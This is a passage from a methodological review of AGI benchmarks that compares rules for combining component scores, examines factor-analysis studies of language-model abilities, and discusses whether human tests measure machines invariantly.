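| **GPT-4's total** | | | **40.5%** | **23%** |

GPT-5's score could therefore be three-quarters of the maximum or well under half, with no change in its performance. GPT-4's range is 13.5% to 42.5%. The ranges overlap slightly, but GPT-4 could outscore GPT-5 only if an evaluator weighted the components differently for each model. With the same weights, GPT-5 can't score lower, because it scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every component. The models would tie only if memory storage, memory retrieval and speed had all the weight.

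The ranking of two systems is less certain when each scores higher on a different component. A hypothetical system that matched GPT-5 except for scoring 50 in mathematics and 40 in memory storage would have an equally weighted total of 56%, one point behind GPT-5. It would move ahead if memory storage were weighted more than 1.25 times as heavily as mathematics. Which system counts as more generally intelligent therefore depends on the weights, and CHC theory doesn't supply them.

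### Averages that penalise imbalance

Whatever the weights, a weighted average lets high scores on some components make up for low scores on others. If memory storage had a weight of 20%, a system that remembered nothing could still score 80%. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential component. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and in many engineered systems the weakest part limits the performance of the whole.

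The objection holds for some tasks but not all. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics despite scoring zero for memory storage, so that weakness didn't limit its performance on short problems. It would matter much more in a year-long research project. How much one component limits the others depends on the task, but any formula for combining the scores has to assume some degree of limitation, even if it is none.

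Fourati uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For *n* component scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

M*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *s*ₙ*ᵖ*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give low scores more influence. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean, which it approaches as *p* approaches 0, is used there. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The table shows the effect on an imaginary system with scores of 90 and 10, followed by Fourati's results for the two real models.

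| Exponent *p* | Name | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average from −1 to 1** | **Coherence measure** | **31.5** | **7** | **24** |

Fourati thinks that the ordinary average is too forgiving and the harmonic mean too harsh. The coherence measure avoids choosing one exponent by plotting M*ₚ* for every *p* from −1 to 1 and taking the area under the curve, divided by the width of the range:

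coherence = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M*ₚ* d*p*.

A system with the same score in every component has a flat curve, so its coherence equals its average. GPT-5's coherence is 24%, compared with its original AGI Score of 58%. GPT-4's coherence is 7%.

The coherence score depends heavily on the chosen range of exponents. GPT-5's curve is close to zero for most negative exponents, so the negative half of the range doubles the width but adds almost nothing to the area. If the range ran from 0 to 1, GPT-5's coherence would be about 46%.

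### What a single zero does

One component determines most of this result. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the whole product zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, called a floor. But the floor then affects the answer. For GPT-5's current profile, the geometric mean is:

- about 10 if the floor is 0.000001
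- about 15 if it is 0.0001
- about 39 if it is 1.

Fourati gives the floor as 0.000001 on a scale of 0 to 100, but GPT-5's published geometric mean of 16 instead fits a floor of 0.0001 and the slightly higher scores in the first version of its profile. Fourati probably divided the scores by 100 before applying the floor, as the formulas in the paper's appendix do. The paper also describes GPT-5's geometric mean as close to zero, which is inconsistent with a value of 16.

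The coherence measure depends less on such tiny floors than the geometric mean does, because it averages over many exponents. But it is extremely sensitive to a component score's first rise above zero. In the next table, nine of GPT-5's current scores stay fixed and only memory storage changes, with a floor of 0.0001.

| Score for memory storage | Ordinary average | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | about 23% |
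| 1 | 57.1% | about 36% |
| 10 | 58% | about 48% |

Two graders could differ by 10 points out of 100 on one component over whether to allow a chatbot's built-in memory feature. That disagreement would change the AGI Score by one percentage point and the coherence measure by about 25.

Using a geometric mean also means treating a score of zero as a complete lack of the ability, but a system can score zero on a component of the AGI Score by narrowly failing every test in it. Averages with low exponents are most sensitive to low scores, and therefore depend most on the part of the scale where pass marks provide the least information about ability.

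The penalty can also seem excessive. A system with full marks in nine components and a zero in the tenth has a coherence of about 38%. A system that scores 40 in all ten has a coherence of 40%, so it ranks higher, although the first system is far better in nine of the ten components. Someone who wants an assistant for a long project might agree with that ranking, but someone who needs a translator would not.

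The combined score also depends on how finely a designer divides the components. Fourati recalculated each component from its sub-scores using geometric means. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 to 19 with the original weights and to about 5 with equal weights, mainly because the model scored zero on adaptation, which is worth one point out of ten. Its score for auditory processing fell from 60 to nearly zero. Fourati takes this as evidence that the published component scores are inflated. The results are also a reason for caution about the method, because a designer who splits an ability into enough parts will eventually find one in which the system scores zero.

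### Does agreement with ARC-AGI-2 support the measure?

Fourati offers evidence from other benchmarks that coherence is the better summary. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and its coherence score was 7%.

This is very weak evidence, because it consists of two models, each compared with a different benchmark. There is also no reason to expect the numbers to match, since the benchmark result is the share of puzzles a model solved and the coherence score is an average of ten abilities. On an easier benchmark, GPT-5's result would have been closer to 58%. GPT-5's coherence is so low mainly because it scored zero for memory storage, but ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test whether a system remembers anything for two days.

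Fourati's second example applies the measure to 17 benchmarks that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro and three other models. Gemini 3 Pro had a coherence of 67%, close to its average score of 72%, even though it scored only 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Its coherence was much higher than GPT-5's partly because none of the 17 benchmarks tested long-term memory, so Gemini 3 Pro had no score of zero. Fourati acknowledges that no total can measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

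Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen sharply, and ARC Prize reported 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The model would need high scores in nearly all ten components for its coherence to match that figure. If it still scored zero for memory storage, its coherence could not exceed about 38%. The comparison remains untested because there is no AGI Score for the model.

### Weights based on human intelligence

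Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, would still average the scores but give central abilities more weight. Reynolds borrows from philosophers of biology, who describe a species as a "homeostatic property cluster". Its members share many traits, and processes such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Reynolds suggests that intelligence is likewise a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together under pressure. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under stress can rely more on what they already know.

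On this account, some abilities matter more because others depend on them. A slow system can still learn over time, but one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds would ideally set the weights by experiment, weakening one ability in an AI system and measuring the damage to the rest. Until someone does so, the proposed weights are

weight = λ × (share of human g-loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of structural importance).

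The first share reflects how strongly tests of an ability correlate with g in people. The second reflects a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. If reasoning had 15% of the g-loadings and 10% of the structural importance, and λ were 0.8, its weight would be 14%. Reynolds recommends reporting the results for values of λ from 0.6 to 0.9, alongside the equally weighted score, so that readers can see how much the weighting matters.

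Reynolds also gives example weights: 14% for reasoning, 13% each for general knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and combined reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed. With these weights, GPT-4's total rises from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%.

Reynolds begins by objecting that equal weights are too lenient towards systems without memory, but the sample weights reduce the penalty for having none from 10 points to 7. Part of the reason is that human g-loadings reflect differences between people, so they can understate the importance of an ability that nearly everyone has, such as storing new memories. Reynolds acknowledges that the loadings are only correlations and calls the weights a provisional starting point.

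The second part of the proposal deals with memory more directly, by measuring whether abilities last. Reynolds defines three indices, each from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability** compares a system's strengths and weaknesses before and after a change in conditions, such as a delay or the removal of a tool.
- **Durable learning** is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows after one, three and seven days, in new sessions without tools.
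- **Error decay** measures how much the system's mistakes diminish over about five attempts with feedback.

Profile stability is based on correlation, so it measures only whether the pattern of strengths stays the same. If every score fell by half, the index would still be perfect. Reynolds therefore also reports how far the average score fell.

Reynolds combines the three indices with a geometric mean, so a system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.55 instead of the ordinary average of 0.67. As with Fourati's measure, a zero on any one index is a problem. If that system's durable learning were 0 instead of 0.2, Reynolds would replace the 0 with a floor of 0.000001, and the combined index would be about 0.01.

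Reynolds makes predictions that could prove the account wrong. If two systems have similar totals but very different stability, the more stable one should do better at long tasks in real use within six months. The paper has no results from real systems, so the case for these indices is still theoretical.

### A minimum in every component

A stricter way to stop strengths from hiding weaknesses is to use the lowest component score as the total. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, despite the large improvement between them. Fourati rejects this rule because the total would change only when the lowest component score did.

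Designers can instead set a minimum score for each component and award a level only to systems that meet every minimum. This approach doesn't require weights or equal units because it doesn't add scores together. But designers have to justify each minimum, and a small error in one component's score can keep a system from reaching the level.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, uses both minimum scores for individual components and a total score. The scale rates AI agents on ten components, including planning, memory, coordination, self-improvement, and how much work they do relative to their cost. To count as "full AGI", a system needs at least 0.90 for autonomy, generality and planning, 0.85 for memory, and lower minimums for several other components. It must also meet other conditions, such as continuing to improve itself.

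Each component runs between two anchors. The lower anchor, *L*, might be the result of a well-tuned language model, and the upper anchor, *U*, the result of a team of human experts. A raw result *r* becomes

(*r* − *L*) ÷ (*U* − *L*),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. If *L* is 40 and *U* is 90, a result of 65 becomes 0.5, and results of 90 and 98 both become 1. As on the AGI Score, a system therefore can't use superhuman ability in one component to make up for a weakness elsewhere.

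Chojecki then takes a weighted geometric mean without a floor, so a single zero makes the total zero. Because the lower anchor is the well-tuned language model, an agent that plans as well as that model gets 0 for planning, and therefore 0 overall, even though it can plan. Chojecki also defines the two lowest levels of the scale as having a score of 0 for self-improvement. Every system at those levels gets a total of zero, whether it is a simple script or a useful assistant, so the total can't show progress from one to the other.

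Whether a minimum rule makes sense also depends on what happens when a system fails it. Requiring adequate ability in every component is a reasonable way to avoid calling a system AGI too soon, but it is a poor safeguard against danger. Reynolds suggests, as an illustration, that independent safety audits could begin when a system's weighted total exceeds 75%, its combined stability exceeds 0.85 and its durable learning exceeds 0.7. A system with exceptional hacking skill and no lasting memory would fail the last condition, so it would not trigger an audit.

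### Leaving out the total

The same two profiles give very different totals under these rules:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Any weights from 5% to 20% | 13.5% to 42.5% | 41% to 75.5% |
| Reynolds's sample weights | 30% | 64% |
| Fourati's coherence measure | 7% | 24% |
| Lowest component | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 is never behind, but its distance from 100% depends mostly on the rule used to combine the component scores. That is a good reason to report only the profile of separate scores, as the OECD does with its nine scales. People who need a single number for a particular purpose can still calculate one with weights and minimum scores that suit it.

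*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example of a law firm that wants an AI system to draft memos. The firm accepts serious defects in at most 3% of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. Defects occur in one of 200 memos about termination clauses (0.5%) and 18 of 200 about reasonable notice of dismissal (9%). If nine in ten of the firm's requests concerned termination clauses, the overall defect rate would be 1.35%, and the system would appear safe for both. Reporting the two rates separately would let the firm use the system only for memos about termination clauses.

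The firm also treats citing a nonexistent source as a "red line". One such citation in a final memo rules out that use, however good the other memos are. The firm can justify this minimum rule for a single kind of error by the harm a false citation would do. A similar rule for general intelligence is much harder to justify, because there is no particular decision or harm to base it on.

Even a profile can hide changes within its components. Suppose a system answers 100 questions before and after their wording is changed. If its score rises by 0.2 on 50 of them and falls by 0.2 on the other 50, the average stays the same although every result has changed. Reynolds found a milder version of this in published data from tests that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was under 1 percentage point, while the median size of the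 changes on individual questions was nearly 7 points. Reynolds therefore wants developers to keep the results for each question and, when those results can't be made public, to let independent auditors examine them.

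## Do the abilities of AI systems vary together as human abilities do?

A total score would be easier to defend if AI systems that did well in one component also tended to do well in the others. In people, correlations between tests support both the CHC abilities and g, but AI systems may not show the same pattern. A rubric designer who uses the CHC abilities therefore needs similar evidence from AI systems or another reason for using them.

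Several researchers have looked for this evidence by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. The table lists four of their studies. The shares in the last column come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Main factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three, the largest with 33% of the variation |
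| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor with 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | One dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | A general component with 90% |

### Three factors from 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first such analysis, using published results from HELM, a large collection of language tests. Most of the correlations between test scores were positive, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the ability to predict the next piece of a text. Ryan Burnell later led the work on Google DeepMind's taxonomy.

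These factors are tentative because 29 AI models are very few for an analysis of 27 tests. The factor model scored 0.70 on a common measure of how well it reproduces the observed correlations, but researchers usually require at least 0.90. A second statistical method grouped the tests in much the same way, but it used the same 29 AI models.

The reasoning factor depends heavily on two of those models, which are closely related versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average, while the next best model scored 1.0, and they account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in the reasoning scores. The factor may therefore describe whatever set them apart from the rest. The two tests with the highest loadings on it measure social bias and resistance to common misconceptions, and neither is an obvious test of reasoning.

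### A general factor without the CHC abilities

Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The published version uses results downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They chose 12 tests to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, mathematical knowledge, and reading and writing.

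Every correlation between the language models' test scores was positive, and the average of 0.73 was well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. By these measures, the positive manifold, which is the tendency of scores on different tests to rise together, is stronger in language models than in humans.

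However, the four CHC abilities did not emerge. The model Ilić and Gignac planned gave less than zero unexplained variation in two of the four abilities, which is impossible. After trying other models, they settled on one with a general factor and a smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They also had to add links between three pairs of tests to make it fit.

Ilić and Gignac counted HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, as one of three tests of fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two, but at 0.95 with a reading test. Kearns explains why such a pattern matters with the example of two mathematics benchmarks, which should correlate more strongly with each other than with a history quiz. If they don't, researchers may have found something that helps on benchmarks in general, but they have no evidence of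 a separate mathematical ability.

The tests' labels could also be wrong. Burnell and colleagues had classified HellaSwag as a test of knowledge, not reasoning. Better-chosen tests might reveal the CHC abilities in language models, but researchers can't assume that they will.

### How a mix of sizes creates a general factor

A strong general factor may partly reflect differences in model size, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The invented scores below show what can happen when a researcher analyses small and large models together.

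| Model | Law | Arithmetic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Small B | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Small C | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Small D | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Large A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Large B | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Large C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Large D | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Across all eight models, every pair of tests correlates at 0.80. A single factor with a loading of √0.80, or about 0.89, on each test reproduces all three correlations and accounts for 80% of the variation. But every correlation is exactly zero among the four small models, and also among the four large ones, so the general factor comes entirely from the 40-point gap between the two groups. Once we know that a model is large, its law score doesn't help us predict its coding score.

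Psychologists face the same problem with children. Ten-year-olds know more words and can do harder sums than five-year-olds, so the two skills would correlate in a group of mixed ages even if they were unrelated among children of the same age. Intelligence tests therefore compare children with others of their own age.

Ilić and Gignac's sample may contain a similar mixture. On the test of American history, the median model scored 79%, but the mean was 65% and the standard deviation was 31 points. Together with the other published statistics, this suggests one cluster of models near the 25% expected from guessing and another with high scores. Model size is at least part of the reason for the general factor, since it correlated at 0.54 with the models' general ability scores. A linear relation with size therefore accounts for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in those scores.

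### Does the factor survive when size is removed?

Kearns tried to separate ability from size using results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and logic problems. The average correlation between its tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation between tasks, but a model that does better than others of its size on one task still tends to do better on the rest.

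Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is an illusion created by size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then added size to the statistical model and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. This produced three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

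A comparison in the thesis undermines this conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no control for size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, rather than the control for size, seems to have broken up the general factor. Something general may also remain despite the split, because the three factors may correlate with one another. In human testing, Carroll found g in correlations of this kind.

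The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on enough text can outperform an older, larger one. Some of the remaining correlation of 0.48 could therefore reflect training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with both general capability and training compute, so even tests meant to measure something other than ability can be part of the positive manifold.

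But controlling for scale can remove too much. If training a larger network gives it a broader ability, subtracting the effect of scale also subtracts that ability. The invented table can't show whether the large models have one broad skill or three unrelated skills that all improved with scale.

### Related models and overlapping tests

Standard factor analysis assumes that test-takers are independent cases drawn from some population, and language models fit this assumption badly. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population changes quickly as new models replace old ones. Many models are also modified copies of the same few originals. Reynolds warns that evidence that seems independent can be linked by shared data or ancestry. If 591 models descended from 20 originals and mostly inherited their strengths and weaknesses,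 the sample would be closer to 20 independent cases than to 591.

Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by comparing the scores, names and sizes of 3,862 models and removing near-copies. Depending on how strict the rules for removal were, 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models remained, and the results were similar in all three samples. This suggests that obvious copies don't explain the results, but models with different names and scores can still derive from the same earlier model.

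In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin and co-authors studied more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks and controlled for the base model from which each one came. Their results suggest that general problem-solving influences the ability to follow instructions, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning. If that is right, abilities could correlate because one contributes to another, much as dynamic mutualism proposes for people. However, the direction of influence they inferred depends on the assumptions of their statistical model. An experiment that improved one ability and measured the others would be stronger evidence.

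The tests can be related too. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests come from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, so a model that handles this format well has an advantage on all nine. Their three composite tests of knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they barely distinguish knowledge of ethics from knowledge of health. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow selection of tests may have inflated the general factor.

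They doubt this is the whole explanation, because even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Another reason for the difference is that language models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which reduces random error and allows higher correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, which is closer to the human figure.

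### What rose and fell in "The Rise and Fall of G"

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether the general factor has changed over time. The paper uses principal component analysis to find the weighted total that captures the most variation in scores, and calls this total G. The data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 have scores on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

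G accounted for 90% of the variation across these 19 models. Part of this reflects steady progress, since later models do better on everything. After Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, the share fell to 77%.

Krakauer then analysed shorter periods separately:

| Period | Share on four benchmarks | Share on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
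| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

Benchmark scores kept rising, but the correlation between them rose and then fell. Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to a change in how AI companies worked: they first followed the same approach of larger models and more data, then began to specialise in areas such as coding, tool use and longer reasoning.

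The evidence for the rise is very weak. With only three models, two components always account for all the variation, so 79% for the first means little. The last figure comes from four models, and Krakauer treats it as descriptive only. The best evidence for the fall is the drop from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. One statistical test found a change in early 2024, but Krakauer cautions that the test was not designed for figures that share most of their data.

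Rising scores could also produce a fall in G without any specialisation. Suppose that two abilities have a true correlation of 0.9 and that each test has 100 questions. Chance adds some variation to every score, which weakens the observed correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of the variation in each test that reflect real differences between models.

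| | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 90% |
| Standard deviation of real differences | 15 points | 3 points |
| Standard deviation from chance | 5 points | 3 points |
| Share that reflects real differences | 90% | 50% |
| Observed correlation | 0.81 | 0.45 |

With five such tests, the first component's share would fall from 85% to 56%, even though the abilities were as closely related as before. The average score in Krakauer's data rose from 59% to 80% between the two main periods, so this effect could explain part of the fall from 92% to 77%. Krakauer acknowledges that benchmarks lose their value for factor analysis as scores approach the maximum, but attributes the fall to "real architectural divergence".

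Krakauer also argues that G hides trade-offs between abilities. After G was subtracted from the scores, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If a student's five marks are each expressed as a difference from that student's own average, the differences must add up to zero, so any mark above the average has to be offset by marks below it. If five tests are weighted equally and their remaining scores vary equally, the average correlation must be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. The observed average is almost exactly what the subtraction alone would produce, so it isn't evidence that improving one ability harms another.

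The pattern around that average may still be informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming. On the four-benchmark set, Krakauer found that four of the six correlations had the same sign in both middle periods. But if the signs were random, at least four would match about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of a lasting structure.

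### A factor is not a mechanism

Even if a general factor survived all these objections, it might not be a single ability inside each model, just as g might not be one in people. Expensive laptops tend to have better screens, faster processors and longer-lasting batteries than cheap ones because manufacturers spend more on all the components, not because a single part improves all three.

A language model might similarly have separate mechanisms for arithmetic and translation that both improve with more training, or it might use some of the same machinery for both. Either could produce identical correlations between benchmarks. To tell them apart, researchers would have to intervene inside a model, for instance by disabling the parts it uses for arithmetic and measuring whether its translation changes. Kearns suggests this kind of work as a next step.

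### Intelligence or achievement?

The title of Ilić and Gignac's paper asks whether their results indicate artificial general intelligence or artificial achievement. By "general intelligence" they mean the pattern of positive correlations, not a human level of ability, so even a group of weak models could show it. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier argued that intelligence requires success on novel tasks, and that current language models may instead show achievement, or expertise acquired in training. Ilić and Gignac therefore chose the neutral name "artificial general ability" and left the question open.

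Krakauer interprets G as the capacity to generalise across problems that require knowledge. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. The correlations fit both views, because a model should do better on many tests if it generalises well or if it was trained on more material in every subject.

This ambiguity is less serious in people. A vocabulary test is a reasonable indicator of general ability among people who grew up with similar schooling and books, because those who learn faster tend to know more words. But developers train some models on far more text than others, so a larger vocabulary may reflect only more exposure. A better test would use tasks unlike anything in the models' training data. If general scores from older benchmarks predicted success on those tasks among models with similar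 training, the case that the scores reflect intelligence would be stronger.

### Do the correlations justify the components or a total?

The studies give little support to the idea that language models' abilities have the same components as people's. In these studies, one factor does not fully explain the models' scores, but the studies divide the abilities differently. Burnell and colleagues separated comprehension from reasoning, Ilić and Gignac found that knowledge and reading grouped together, and Krakauer grouped arithmetic with programming. Kearns's three main factors differ partly in the difficulty of the tasks they cover. The first covers simple tasks, such as counting objects. The third covers tasks with many steps that mostly only the largest models can do, such as tracking objects as they are shuffled.

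Components should also be reported separately because poor memory and poor arithmetic cause different problems for users, even if the same models tend to have both. In addition, the studies don't show whether most of the AGI Score's components are distinct, because they used text benchmarks and did not test hearing, speed or memory over several days. The scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues don't show this either, because they cover only two models, and any correlation that can be calculated from two models is exactly 1 or −1.

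The case for a total score is stronger for ranking models. When scores correlate as highly as they do in these studies, most reasonable weightings will rank the models similarly. That supports using a single number to compare text-based models like those studied, none of which was released in 2026.

A general factor does not justify interpreting an AGI Score of 57% as a share of general intelligence, because the factor is calculated from correlations, which do not depend on how high or low the scores are overall. If every coding score in the invented table were 20 points lower, every model would be worse at coding, but all the correlations would still be 0.80. AI systems could therefore have a strong general factor even if they all lacked the same ability, such as long-term memory storage, which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lacked.

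## Does a test score mean the same for a machine as for a person?

Even if AI abilities varied together exactly as human ones do, a test could be easier or harder for a machine than for an equally able person. The AGI Score compares a system with a well-educated adult, and Google DeepMind's protocol would report the percentage of adults a system outperforms. Both comparisons require measurement invariance, meaning that a person and a machine of equal ability have the same expected results.

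### Equal ability, unequal scores

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a formal definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*).

*X* is the test result, *ξ* is the ability the designers want to measure, *y* is a particular level of that ability, and *g* is the test-taker's group. *F* gives the probability of scoring at or below a given mark. The equation means that once we know a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a person or a machine should not change our forecast of the result.

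Suppose a woman and an AI system reason equally well, and each would have a 50% chance of solving a certain puzzle on first sight. But the system's training data included the puzzle and its solution, so it answers correctly almost every time. The system is then about twice as likely as the woman to answer correctly, even though their ability is the same, so invariance fails.

Now suppose that a test has 100 such puzzles and the system has memorised 40 of them:

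| Share of unseen puzzles the solver can solve | Person's expected score | Machine's expected score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| 50% | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 90% | 90 | 94 | 4 |

If people average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, the machine in the middle row ranks at the 84th percentile, although its reasoning is only average. An evaluator can't correct this by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the error is largest for the weakest machines. In the simple model

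score = *α* + *λ* × ability + chance,

memorising the answers raises the starting point, *α*, from 0 to 40 and lowers the slope, *λ*, from 1 to 0.6.

A weaker condition, called metric invariance, requires only the slopes to match. A test could meet this condition even if an awkward answer format lowered every machine's score by 10 points. A 15-point gap between two machines would then reflect the same difference in ability as a 15-point gap between two people, but a machine would still score 10 points lower than an equally able person.

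Researchers test for invariance by estimating *α* and *λ* from a sample of people and a sample of machines and checking whether the values differ. Deciding what counts as a sample of machines is difficult. Sühr and colleagues point out that some researchers treat a language model as one test-taker, while others treat it as a population because it can answer in the role of many characters. Published AGI Score results cover only two models, far too few for this test.

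### Why machines and people can earn the same score differently

Contamination, or training on test material, is the best-known cause. Graders of the AGI Score can rephrase a question to expose a memorised answer, but rephrasing doesn't help if a developer has trained the system on thousands of puzzles of the same type. The problem predates language models. In 1964 Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses this program to illustrate how developers can work out the abstract form of a problem themselves and write the solution into the program. New puzzles of the same form would not have revealed that Evans had done much of the reasoning himself.

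Small changes in wording can also affect a machine more than a person. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that language models often answer related questions in a personality test consistently, with a reliability above 0.8. But their answers can change when researchers use a different version of the same test. A reliability figure from a single version therefore makes the result look more dependable than it is.

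Tokenisation, which splits a language model's input into chunks called tokens, may distort memory tests as well as spelling tests. If a model receives the number 482915 as the tokens 482 and 915, repeating it requires recalling two items rather than six, but reversing it requires knowing the digits inside each token. Scores could therefore overstate a model's memory on repetition tasks and understate it on reversal tasks.

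People and machines may also reach the same answer in different ways. Sühr and colleagues cite research in which language models did better when the correct answer was a common string of text, even though the reasoning required did not depend on how common the answer was.

A model that gives the same answer to every question on a personality test can look like an ordinary person. On a scale from 1 to 5, it might answer 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer to 2, so the average is 3. In one large human sample, the averages for the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

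Invariance can also fail between two machines. The MMLU benchmark has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If further training raised a model's law score by 10 percentage points, its chemistry score could fall by 58 points without lowering its average. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that training in law had raised the model's general intelligence.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, the models' scores changed but their order stayed much the same. But Sühr and colleagues say such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and machines aren't, so a machine's lead over people on one task may not carry over to another.

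### What happened when researchers gave human questionnaires to language models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. They ran each model five times and varied the questions in three ways. They also gave the original and reworded questions to 150 people in the United States.

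Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the questions. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt also made little difference, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism questionnaire. The sexism questionnaire normally has six options, so a model that answered at random both times would keep about 17%.

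The correlations between the questionnaires looked more like those found in people. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47, as psychologists would expect. Two other correlations, 0.43 and −0.37, also had the predicted sign. But this is weak support, because with 17 models the 95% confidence interval around 0.47 runs from about 0 to 0.8.

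Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with how the models behaved when writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. A valid questionnaire should rank the models in roughly the same order as their behaviour does. Instead, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. The models with the lowest scores for sexism and racism tended to behave worse on those tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised warmth and generosity, which can count against female candidates.

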